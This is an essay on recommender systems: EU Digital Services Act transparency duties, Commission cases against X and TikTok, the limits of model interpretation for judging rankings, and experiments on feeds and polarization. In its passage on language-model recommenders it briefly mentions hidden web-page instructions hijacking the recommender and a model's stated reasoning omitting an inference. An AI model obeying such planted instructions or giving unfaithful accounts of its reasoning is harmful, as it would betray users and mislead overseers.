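The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's law on online platforms. Article 27 requires platforms to set out in their terms and conditions the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, along with any options users have to change them. Here "parameters" means the criteria that matter most in deciding what users see, not parameters in the machine learning sense. Platforms must also give the reasons for the relative importance of these criteria.

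That duty suits EdgeRank, which has three named ingredients, better than it suits Phoenix. X could write that it ranks posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, based on the user's past likes, replies and reposts. This would be accurate, and X could make it more precise by adding the action weights. But readers still couldn't tell from it whether the network had used those actions to infer the user's politics.

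Article 40 also requires the largest platforms to give regulators the data needed to check whether they comply with the law and, on request, to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithmic systems, including recommenders. Approved researchers can obtain data through a national regulator to study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. A platform can ask the regulator to change a researcher's request if meeting it would expose trade secrets or weaken security. It is debatable whether the data researchers are entitled to includes a model's trained parameters.

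An explanation from a platform under Article 40 is still the platform's own account, so it could be plausible without being faithful. Other articles give stronger powers to the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms. The Commission can inspect a platform and order it to provide access to its algorithms and explain them. With that access, the Commission could ask X to repeat Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's erasure test on the production model instead of an approximate copy.

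### The Commission and X

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over the risks of its recommender. In January 2026 it extended them to X's newly announced switch to a Grok-based recommender. On the same day it opened a separate investigation into the Grok chatbot, which X users had used to digitally undress people in photographs.

The recommender's design and the chatbot's images raise different questions. For the chatbot, the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks and whether it reported on them before launch. Failing to do so would infringe Articles 34, 35 and 42, according to Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*. A regulator could find a breach of these duties from documents, without examining a model.

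The documents may also have gaps. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk, although X had built it into the platform. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. An outsider who relied on these reports would not have known to inspect Grok.

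In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for giving researchers inadequate access to data, as well as for deceptive design and a lack of transparency in advertising. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to correct violations of the Digital Services Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

TikTok's case has moved faster on recommendations. The European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's recommender breaks the DSA through a "rabbit hole effect" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) dates the finding to 6 November. TikTok can still contest it before the Commission makes a final decision.

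In early December 2026, Vergnolle still described the outcome of the Grok investigation as pending. When the Commission announced the proceedings in January, it said it would gather evidence through requests for information, interviews and inspections, according to dawn.fi's *Euroopan komissio tutkii X:n ja Grokin suosittelujärjestelmiä digipalvelusäädöksen nojalla* (2026). An inspection could include the trained parameters, but public accounts of the case do not establish whether officials have examined them. If officials received a copy of Phoenix without users' histories, they could not test its billions of parameters on real users.

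## Does knowing what a model has encoded show whether its rankings are good?

Even if the Commission obtained both Phoenix and users' histories, and found that the model had encoded people's politics and used this information to rank posts, officials would still not know whether the rankings were bad. A socialist who follows socialist politicians probably wants to see their posts, and a feed could hardly serve this user well if it ignored everything connected with politics.

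Judging a model's rankings from a fact about the model requires a norm, which is a claim about what a ranking should achieve or how a recommender should produce it. If the norm concerns outcomes, such as what people see and how it affects them, evidence from inside the model can be only a clue to whether the rankings meet it. That evidence may be exactly what is needed when the norm concerns how the rankings are produced.

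### A prediction is not a standard

A learned model predicts what people will do. Suppose it correctly gives post A a 10% chance of a like and an 8% chance of an angry reply, and gives post B 9% and 1%. Two platforms rank posts by a weighted sum of its predictions, and both give likes a weight of 1. The first gives angry replies a weight of 5, so A ranks higher, scoring 0.50 to B's 0.14. The second gives them a weight of −5, so B ranks higher, scoring 0.04 to A's −0.30. The learned model is the same on both platforms, so studying it can't reveal which one has the better feed.

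An analyst who also read the weights could see which posts each platform promotes, but would still have to decide whether promoting angry replies is bad. It might be fine in a forum where residents complain to the council about potholes.

Knowing what most people prefer doesn't show whether the rankings are good either. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people's preferences can't determine which moral principle to adopt, since a whole population could support slavery and still be wrong. This objection matters less for films than for news. If the aim is for Gus to enjoy his evening, a film service mostly needs to predict accurately what he will enjoy. But someone has to choose that aim, and a model trained on clicks may not predict enjoyment.

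### What people click and what they would choose

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents...*, distinguish revealed preferences from considered ones. Revealed preferences are the choices people make among the options they notice, while considered preferences are the choices they would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. For example, many people complain about the tone of online debate but still engage with posts that outrage them.

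Suppose Gus spends an hour most nights watching videos of people arguing about football and wishes he didn't. An analyst might find a feature for this taste, label it correctly and confirm that it puts these videos at the top of his feed. Another user, Ben, has watched exactly the same videos and is glad he did. SASRec computes a user's vector from the history alone, so it gives Gus and Ben the same vector. Even a faithful interpretation of that vector can't show which of them regrets watching the videos.

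A model could distinguish them if it had more than viewing data. Many platforms predict how users would answer survey questions, and some let users ask to see less of something. But Lazar and colleagues note that typically only a small minority of people use such controls.

Considered preferences are also hard to establish, because nobody can observe what Gus would choose with perfect self-control. He may say he wants fewer football arguments because he thinks he ought to. Interpretation can help by giving him something specific to react to. If he reads an accurate list of the interests that shape his feed and rejects one, that is some evidence that his clicks and his considered preferences differ, though it comes from his response as well as from the model.

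### Values that no single ranking has

Suppose a music service has 1,000 listeners and two new musicians, and its model gives every listener a 51% chance of liking musician A and a 49% chance of liking musician B. If the service ranks by these predictions, A gets the top place for all 1,000 listeners, B never gets it, and about 510 listeners like A. If the service instead gives each musician the top place for half the listeners, about 500 like the musician ranked first for them, ten fewer than before.

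Each listener got the slightly better bet, so none has much to complain about. An analyst who inspected the model would find only a small preference for A. The analyst would discover any unfairness in the distribution by counting who got the top places.

The model and the listeners' histories together determine every ranking, so the whole pattern can be calculated from them. But anyone who calculates it is studying the model's output rather than what it has encoded. Interpretation is more useful for changing the pattern. For instance, Ahmadov and Mansoury made exposure more equal by adjusting features linked to popularity, but they needed the Gini index to know that it had worked.

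Some shared values are even harder to find in a recommender. Lazar and colleagues point out that people may want a public sphere that supports democratic deliberation, but they can't express that wish by clicking. A model trained on clicks has no direct record of it to learn from.

### Explaining a choice and justifying it

Even a completely faithful explanation of a choice doesn't show whether the choice was right. Babic and colleagues rely on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an action. In one of their examples, John suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the blood service will test it and tell him the result. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone at risk.

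A model may rank *The Color Purple* above *Braveheart* for Gus because older viewers like it, but that doesn't settle whether a service should choose people's films by their age.

Babic and colleagues conclude that people affected by automated decisions need justifications, not explanations. They compare this to an appeals court, which reviews whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what privately motivated the decision. On their view, we can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. A model is justifiable if there is an acceptable moral case for how its use distributes benefits and harms.

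Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, an article on government algorithms, lists five things that an institution could justify:

- the decision in an individual case
- the decision rule
- the choice of what to optimise
- how, and how well, the developers trained the algorithm to optimise it
- the effects on society

Interpreting a recommender mainly helps people understand its individual decisions and the rule it uses to make them. A company's choice to optimise for watch time may have shaped every embedding, but the embeddings don't show whether that choice was justified.

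However, the comparison with an appeals court has an exception, since Babic and colleagues accept in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. They also imagine a simple, transparent and otherwise fair formula for allocating organs that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system isn't enough to make us trust it, but reading the formula also gives us good reason to distrust it. Evidence from inside a system can therefore justify rejecting it, even when similar evidence could never be enough to approve it.

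### Norms about the process

Babic and colleagues acknowledge that someone might believe a patient's race should never enter into decisions about organs, whatever the consequences. Counting who received organs can't show whether a hospital has followed this rule.

Suppose a service shows an engineering job to 60% of men and 40% of women. In one version of its model, a gender direction raises the job's score for men. In another, the score depends only on whether someone has read articles about engineering, which 60% of the men and 40% of the women have. Both versions produce the same outcomes, but a norm against using gender clearly rules out only the first, while a norm requiring equal exposure rules out both.

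Babic and colleagues describe a case in which doctors decide to treat the sickest flu patients and then find that they refuse Black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may still be justified if the white patients are sicker, but it may not be if the doctors fail to recognise illness in Black patients. So even people who want justifications instead of explanations sometimes have to find out why a system produced its results.

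In practice, tests of a model are often less conclusive than in the engineering example. Erasing a gender direction also erases information about tastes that correlate with gender, and a failed probe doesn't rule out that the model uses a trait. The norm may also be unclear. For example, reading engineering articles may be a good clue to gender. Ranking people by it might not count as using gender if the norm is meant to stop companies judging people by their group, but it might if the norm is meant to stop old inequalities from continuing. We have to decide what the norm is for before any test can show whether the model has broken it.

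Other process norms forbid exploiting someone's weakness, and whether an explanation reveals exploitation can depend on how detailed it is. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, imagines that YouTube recommends a conspiracy video because it resembles ones the user has already watched. A more detailed explanation might add that people who watch conspiracy videos are more likely to binge, and that the system selects similar videos for that reason. Both explanations identify something that made a difference to the recommendation, but only the second gives us a reason to object.

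### A feature that tracks distress

Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a feature that is active when someone's recent behavior resembles that of people who later told researchers they had been in distress. For one user, the feature has a strength of 0.8. The table shows how much it adds to the scores of three items, each on a different service and each competing with a comedy clip.

| Item | Score without the feature | Added by the feature | Final score |
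|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Crisis helpline | 0.10 | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Sad song | 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Gambling offer | 0.30 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.70 |

Each of the three items ranks above the comedy clip but falls below it when we switch off the distress feature. So the model has encoded distress and uses it, and this explains all three rankings. The internal evidence is equally strong in each case, but most people would judge the three rankings very differently.

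The gambling offer breaks a norm against taking advantage of people when they are vulnerable. It would be objectionable even if this user ignored it, or accepted it and won. Evidence from inside the model can be decisive here because the offer looks like any other advertisement from the outside.

But the evidence has to show that the feature tracks distress. If it tracks being awake at 3 a.m. instead, it will also be active for nurses on night shifts, and the objection is weaker. There is also a gap like the one in Taylor's example, because the model may have learned only that people with this feature click on gambling offers more often. Finding out whether they click because distress makes the offers harder to resist would require research on people, not just the model's numbers.

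The company may not have intended this. Its employees may have asked for more clicks without knowing that the model had learned to get them from distressed people. Once an analyst has shown them the feature, they can no longer say they didn't know, and they can be blamed for choosing to leave it in place.

The helpline is harder to judge from what the model has encoded. It seems a good use of the feature, but that depends on whether the message helps people and how often it is shown to those who don't need it. If 100 of 10,000 users are in distress, and the feature is active for 80 of them and for 5% of everyone else, then 495 of the 575 people who see the message, about 86%, don't need it. That may be acceptable for a small notice with a phone number, but not for a call to the police. Some people also think a company shouldn't infer distress at all, so they would object to the model encoding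 it, whatever the service then recommends.

The sad song might comfort one listener and keep another miserable. Some people choose sad music when they feel low and would choose it again on reflection. The feature identifies the people whose reactions a researcher should study, but it doesn't show what those reactions will be.

Removing the feature might not protect anyone from the gambling company, which could raise its offers between two and four in the morning and reach many of the same people. A norm that forbids only using a distress feature would allow this. Preventing it would require a broader process norm that covers substitutes for distress, or an outcome norm about how many vulnerable people receive gambling offers.

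### Is anyone owed an explanation?

So far, interpretation has been useful only for finding out whether rankings meet some norm. Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* gives explanation a larger role. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. The companies that run large feeds have this power. He argues that even if they use it for good ends, they need to follow proper procedures and have the right to use it.

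Lazar argues that members of the public must also be able to check that these conditions are met. If a state governs well but citizens can't find out whether it follows its own rules, its good decisions don't make its power legitimate. People who can't tell whether a powerful institution treats them as equals don't stand in an equal relationship to it. He therefore thinks that justifying a decision isn't enough, since the justification leaves out how the powerful reached the decision and whether they had the authority to make it.

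A company owes this duty mainly to the political community, and not only to the person a decision affects. It has to be able to explain the system if someone asks, but it doesn't have to explain every post to every user. Where publishing the details would help spammers, the company can give those details to the public's representatives instead.

The strongest reply is that we rely on many things we don't understand. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol. Researchers still don't fully know how it works, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee medicines. Lazar answers that medicine has three advantages: we can test whether a treatment works, we have good reason to trust our doctors, and their interests mostly match ours.

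Recommenders do worse on all three. Platforms can run randomised tests, but people disagree about what result would show that a feed is good. Many users distrust the companies, and a company that profits from an extra hour of viewing has different interests from a user who needs to sleep. It's also unclear what "reliable" should mean for a feed in Babic and colleagues' account. A painkiller is reliable if it relieves pain, but a feed that reliably predicts clicks may still be bad for its users, so the case for relying on it depends almost entirely on whether it is justifiable.

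The two positions are closer than they look, because much of what Lazar wants explained is outside the learned model. He wants to know which rules a system applies, what data its developers used, who authorised it and whether it treats like cases alike. Human officials can often answer such questions without discussing their private motives. But he also wants evidence that a system responds to features that matter to the decision and that small changes in the input don't overturn the result, and getting that evidence requires testing the model.

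Lazar's argument applies more strongly to some recommenders than others. When a platform governs public debate on society's behalf, for example by acting against disinformation, he would hold it to nearly the same standards as a government. A company that only operates with society's permission must still show that it has that permission, but may not have to meet every procedural standard. A film service looks more like the second case, while X's feed has elements of both.

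Kate Vredenburgh (2021) defended an individual right to explanation. Taylor adopts her point that such a right exists only if explanations are valuable enough to justify the burden of providing them. Explanations can help people change a result or notice unfair treatment, but Taylor doubts that this is enough to establish a right. It may be impossible to find what made the difference in a complex model, and it may not make sense to ask for a model's reasons at all. Companies would also face far more scrutiny than bank managers ever did.

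Taylor proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a recommender damages the channels of information that a democracy needs, we can act without knowing how it did so. This is sensible when a company won't let outsiders inspect its model. However, an approach based only on outcomes would treat the two versions of the engineering recommender alike, and could miss the difference in her YouTube example. Taylor accepts that it is unclear how well the approach would protect fairness and autonomy. Her doubts about whether we can find what made the difference are also partly empirical, and deletion tests can sometimes settle them for a recommender.

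An explanation can also be correct and still leave people with little power. Pamuk argues that when a government tells people what to change to get a better decision, it gains influence over their lives. She gives the example of parents who must follow an algorithm's advice to keep their child. Feeds raise a similar problem, though the stakes are much lower. A platform might tell Gus that he'll see fewer football arguments if he stops watching them. He can change what he watches, but he still can't challenge the decision to reward arguments. Pamuk thinks that publishing technical details mostly empowers experts. She would rather have governments justify a system's purpose and its effects on society as a whole.

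### Does the fault lie in explaining afterwards?

In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that common explanation methods are presented as giving a model's actual reasons but give something else. They mainly discuss LIME and its local surrogates, whose explanations they call "insincere-by-design". A different surrogate could fit the same prediction and give a different explanation. No simple surrogate can match a complex model everywhere, because one that did would be the same model.

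This criticism is convincing for surrogates, but it doesn't apply equally to every method. A deletion test runs the recommender itself on a changed history, so there is no second model that could misrepresent it. Erasing a direction from the embeddings also tests the original model. The criticism applies more to a sparse autoencoder, because it replaces the embedding with an imperfect reconstruction and its labels come from people or a language model. It applies even more to a language model that describes a user in prose, since the language model may add things it learned elsewhere.

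The main problem is presenting a stand-in for the model as the model itself, or treating an account of how the model works as proof that it works well. An explanation that comes after the decision can still be correct, just as a doctor can find the cause of an illness after the patient recovers. Babic and colleagues also accept that justifications usually come afterwards.

### Models that people can read

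Babic and Cohen report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop using stand-ins to explain black-box models and instead use interpretable models, such as short decision trees or formulas that add up a few inputs. The explanation of a decision is then the calculation that produced it, so the explanation can't be unfaithful.

Babic and Cohen prefer readable models to post-hoc explanation, but they warn that readable models will sometimes be less accurate. Babic and colleagues add that with complicated data such as text and images, a simple model that performs as well may be hard to find or may not exist. They also doubt that the developers of leading models want to replace those models. For recommenders, the loss of accuracy may depend on how one measures accuracy, as it did for Stark's model of user stereotypes.

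A simple formula is not always readable. EASE is linear, but it has far too many weights for a person to take in, and the negative ones are easy to misread. To be readable, a recommender needs both a simple formula and few inputs, with meanings that people can understand.

A platform could choose acceptable inputs, such as topic, age of the post and accounts followed, and let training find only the weights. Babic and colleagues argue that people may still need machine learning when they already know which considerations are acceptable. For example, a law school could agree to judge applicants by college grades and a test score and still need help finding the best way to combine them.

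Such a recommender would make some process norms easy to check. If distress is not an input and no other input stands in for it, the model can't use it. But stand-ins are hard to rule out, since topics can carry information about politics and the time of day can carry information about distress. Readability also doesn't change what the training data contain. If the platform trained the formula on clicks, anyone could see how it predicts that Gus will watch football arguments, but the formula wouldn't show whether he should see them.

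### Profiles in plain language

Lazar and colleagues propose a recommender built around a large language model. It would keep a written account of each user's preferences and of relevant social values, and a record of what the user has already seen. It would then find new items and rank them by reasoning about how well they match those preferences and values. A user could write that he wants slapstick films and no football arguments after ten o'clock, ask why an item appeared, and correct his profile if it was wrong.

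Written profiles would narrow the gap between clicks and considered preferences, because users could say what they want instead of leaving the system to infer it from their behaviour. They would also replace an unlabelled vector with text that people can check. Accuracy may not suffer much, because Lazar and colleagues cite research in which written profiles performed about as well as matrix factorization. But they acknowledge that no one had yet shown that language models could reliably track one person's preferences and values over time.

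An analyst can read a profile without knowing how the language model uses it. Suppose Gus's profile mentions that he recently got divorced and sleeps badly. The language model could infer that he is in distress and rank gambling offers higher, even though the profile never uses the word "distress". If Gus asks why he saw the offer, the model's answer may leave out this inference. Lazar and colleagues accept that a language model's written reasoning is not currently perfectly faithful. An analyst would again have to probe the model, or delete the two facts from the profile and have the model rank the items again.

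| Problem | Small readable model | Language model with a written profile |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation may not match the model | Solved | Remains, because the model's stated reasoning may be unfaithful |
| Users can't read how the system represents them | Solved if there are few, clear inputs | Solved for the profile, but not for what the model infers from it |
| Clicks differ from considered preferences | Remains if the model learns from clicks | Smaller if users write and correct their profiles |
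| One trait may stand in for another | Easier to find, but remains | Remains |
| Someone must decide what a good ranking is | Remains | Remains, though people can write their decision into the instructions |

Lazar and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. Language models cost more to run than ordinary recommenders, and many people want a feed that requires no effort. A malicious web page could contain hidden instructions that take control of the recommender, which would hold a detailed profile of its user. Platforms might also add written profiles and still collect as much behavioural data as before. Lazar and colleagues would prefer people to run their own recommenders, so that no company controls what everyone sees.

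That would spread power more widely, but it wouldn't guarantee that attention was distributed fairly. If each of the 1,000 listeners had a personal recommender that slightly preferred musician A to musician B, B would still never get the top place. The listeners could agree to tell their recommenders to give new musicians a more equal chance. But they would have to decide how equal, and someone would have to count the top places across all 1,000 feeds to see whether the instruction had worked.

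## What does a normative evaluation need besides the model?

Researchers can check whether new musicians get a fair share of the top places by counting them in the rankings. But many norms concern how the rankings affect people. A feed might leave its users dissatisfied, for example, or make them more hostile to their political opponents. To find out, researchers have to ask the users, or change the feed and measure what happens.

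### Do people want the posts they engage with?

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two feeds for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

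The tweets that Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Readers liked the selected tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06, but rated the selected political tweets 0.18 lower than the chronological political tweets.

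An analyst with the ranker and the available tweets could have discovered part of this by running the ranker and counting the angry tweets. Milli and colleagues got similar results when GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets' emotions. But the analyst couldn't have learned from the ranker's predictions of retweets and replies that people valued the chosen political tweets less than those they would have seen without the ranker.

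The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's own ranking. However, almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed can therefore give people what they say they want and still fail to meet a norm of political tolerance.

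That result may depend on the small pool of tweets. There were only about twenty per person, and Twitter's ranking had picked half of them. A larger pool might have included polite posts from the other side that people would have welcomed. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Changing the feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked X's feed without X's help. In the summer of 2024, a browser extension sent the feeds of 1,256 American participants to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. For a week, the extension moved hostile posts down for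 some people and inserted extra ones for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The first estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 4.1, so the true effect could be tiny or twice the estimate. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. The study covered only partisans who used X on a computer and saw a fair amount of politics, and it measured attitudes the day after the experiment ended.

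The extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one group and raised it by 23% in the other, yet the effects on people's feelings were about the same size. So an analyst who knew exactly how a new ranking would change people's feeds could not have calculated from that alone how much it would change their feelings.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the ranking X itself used in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 active American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and assigned each person's feed at random. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25%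 of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had already influenced which accounts people followed. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and they would still see those activists' posts if they returned to the chronological feed. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, part of the algorithm's effect is in the lists of accounts users follow, and an analyst who examined only the ranker would miss it.

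However, only 24% of participants had started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so the comparison between switching on and switching off is not randomised. Differences in age, education and other recorded characteristics don't explain the asymmetry, but differences in personality might. For most participants, the researchers also had only self-reports of whether they had kept to the assigned feed.

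This matters for interpreting an older result. In a study published in 2023, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. They found no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes, although the change altered how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms. The experiment tested only what happens when a platform switches the algorithm off, so it doesn't show that the ranking had no political influence. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect from switching it off on X.

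*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the newer experiments, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 participants. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a typical person by about one percentile. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day.

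One of the rankings added articles from credible and politically varied news sources to increase people's knowledge of the news. It had no significant effect on news knowledge, but it reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations. An analyst could have confirmed from the ranking that the articles were there, but would probably have wrongly predicted what people would learn from them.

The same ranking also worsened people's experiences on the platforms by 0.068 standard deviations. The experiment can't determine whether this harm matters more than the improvement in polarization. It was also limited because it changed feeds only on computers, 62% of participants leaned Democratic, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

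### One turn of the feedback loop

Experiments like these change the feeds of only a few thousand people. When a platform changes its ranking for everyone, the new ranking also produces the data for the next model.

Suppose 1,000 people each see two videos, a football argument and some match highlights, and enjoy both equally. They click on 10% of the videos in first place and 5% of those in second place, whatever the subject. By chance, the first model puts the argument first for 600 people and the highlights first for 400.

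| | Argument | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| People who see it first | 600 | 400 |
| Clicks from first place (10%) | 60 | 40 |
| Clicks from second place (5%) | 20 | 30 |
| Total clicks | 80 | 70 |

If the platform retrains on these totals, the new model predicts an 8% chance of a click on the argument and 7% on the highlights, so it puts the argument first for everybody. In the next round the argument gets 100 clicks and the highlights get 50, so the predictions become 10% and 5%. After two rounds, the model has learned a strong preference for the argument that none of the users has.

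An analyst who inspected this model would correctly report that it favours arguments, but the report would be misleading about the users. The platform could find the error by showing the videos in random order, which would give each about 75 clicks. It could also compare only videos in the same position, since both have a 10% click rate in first place.

Correcting for position doesn't remove the influence of earlier rankings on what people follow. Suppose ten of the 100 people who clicked on the argument also started following the account behind it. Their follows will give the next model good evidence that they want the account's videos. Gauthier and colleagues measured something similar in their participants' chronological feeds. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those switched to the algorithmic feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological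 feeds than those who stayed. This estimate comes from the minority of participants who let the researchers record their feeds.

The loop also affects the people who write posts. If angry posts get more attention, some authors will write more of them, and those posts will appear in chronological feeds too. Milli and colleagues point out that their comparison could understate the ranking's long-term effect, because earlier rankings may already have changed the chronological feed. Stray and colleagues likewise expect polarization to fall further if a platform adopted their rankings for everyone, since authors would have a reason to write differently. This is plausible, but their experiment could not test it.

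Some effects may not show up in individuals. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed consistently makes the debate as a whole less segregated, although Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on individual polarization. These findings are compatible, because people could encounter a wider mix of others without feeling warmer towards them. However, the first finding is an estimate of what would happen under a different feed, not the result of a randomised trial.

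### Turning a value into a number

Testing whether a feed serves a value such as diversity requires first deciding what to measure. An earlier paper by Stray and colleagues describes how platforms usually do this. Designers notice a problem and name it, for example "clickbait". They then develop a way to find instances of it, often by training a classifier on examples that people have labelled, and adjust the recommender to show more or fewer of those instances.

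A common measure of diversity is the average difference between the items in a list. A list of news articles with one each on football, cooking, gardening and a local election is diverse by this measure, but a newspaper editor might care more about whether readers see both sides of the election. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) therefore proposed five measures based on theories of democracy. One of them, representation, concerns the share of attention each viewpoint gets.

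*RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) puts these measures into a common form. Each compares two distributions, Q for the recommended articles and P for whatever they should be compared with, such as all the articles available that day. The article in position R has a weight of 1/R, because readers are more likely to see articles near the top.

Suppose a town is arguing about a new bypass. Of the articles available, 75% are for it and 25% are against. A recommender shows a reader three articles for the bypass, followed by one against. Their weights, in order, are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, which add up to 2.08. The article against the bypass therefore gets 0.25/2.08 = 12% of the weight, and the other three get 88%.

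The distance between P and Q is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = √(H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q))

M is the average of P and Q, and H is the entropy, −Σ x log₂ x, which is larger when the shares are more even. D is 0 if P and Q are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. Here M is 81.5% for and 18.5% against, so

D = √(0.6909 − 0.6703) ≈ 0.14

Without the weights, D would be 0, since three articles out of four is exactly 75%. The choice of weights also matters, because NDCG's gentler discount would give the last article 17% of the weight instead of 12%.

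If the recommender moves the article against the bypass to the top, that article gets 48% of the weight and D rises to 0.20. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the list is supposed to achieve. *RADio\** (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) describes three possible targets: showing viewpoints in proportion to how common they are, in equal shares, or in inverse proportion, so that less common ones get more space. We can use each target as P and compare the two lists with it.

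| Target | For / against | D with the opposing article last | D with the opposing article first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 75% / 25% | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Equal | 50% / 50% | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Inverse | 25% / 75% | 0.56 | 0.24 |

The first list is closer to the proportional target, and the second is closer to the other two. The articles and the formula are the same for both lists.

A high score can't replace a target, because it doesn't show the direction of the difference. *D-RDW* (2025) tests news recommenders on a dataset that mentions political parties unequally, so it aims for a large distance from the dataset. But in the bypass example, a list with four articles in favour and none against is 0.37 from the available articles. That is further than the list with the opposing article first, although most people would call the one-sided list less diverse. *Democratizing News Recommenders*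 (2025) warns that these scores are not inherently good or bad.

RADio also measures only the list. An article against the bypass can top the list without anyone reading it or changing their mind. A newspaper that wants informed readers would still have to test what they know, and the experiment by Stray, Baker and colleagues shows that adding news doesn't necessarily increase their knowledge.

### Who chooses the target?

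Each target in the bypass example belongs to a different view of democracy. Proportional representation suits a "participatory" view, in which the news should reflect society and prepare people to take part in it. Equal shares suit a "deliberative" view, which values calm debate between positions. Inverse shares suit a "critical" view, which gives space to voices that people rarely hear. A fourth, "liberal" view leaves the choice to each reader and sets no target for representation. Vrijenhoek and colleagues regard none of these as inherently better and say the media organisation has to choose, in discussion with the people involved.

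That is reasonable for a newspaper, whose editors already decide what to print and whose readers can choose another paper. It is less convincing for a platform that many competing newspapers depend on. Stray and colleagues warned in 2021 that current practice favours problems that affect designers and their friends, as well as the designers' own moral views. In a later paper, they say that the values of everyone affected should count, including people who make the content and people who don't use the service.

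Asking people may reveal disagreement about what a value means. In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners about recommenders on Chinese platforms that sell local services such as meals. The two groups had different ideas of fairness, and users thought practitioners did too little about privacy and trustworthiness. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but it does show that a company can't assume its users share its definition of fairness.

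One way to handle disagreement is a vote. Stray and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, describe a volunteer food delivery service that had to decide which recipients should get each donation. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences. For every decision, the models ranked the options, and the rankings were combined by giving points for each position. The system's developers reported that the results were fairer and that people also perceived them as fairer. Someone still had to decide who could take part and how much each group's vote would count. Those decisions would be much harder for a social network with users in a hundred countries.

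### Which evidence answers which question?

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What inspecting the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ranking use a trait? | Changes to the trait's representation, or inputs that differ only in the trait | Most of the answer, including traits the model inferred without being given them |
| Are users satisfied? | Surveys about particular posts, and people's later judgements of their feeds | Which predictions push unwanted posts up the ranking |
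| Does the feed change attitudes? | Randomised experiments that measure attitudes | Which kinds of post to vary, and whether a new model still promotes them |
| Is exposure fair? | A count of who gets the top places, compared with a chosen target | Which features cause a gap, and when it is likely to return |

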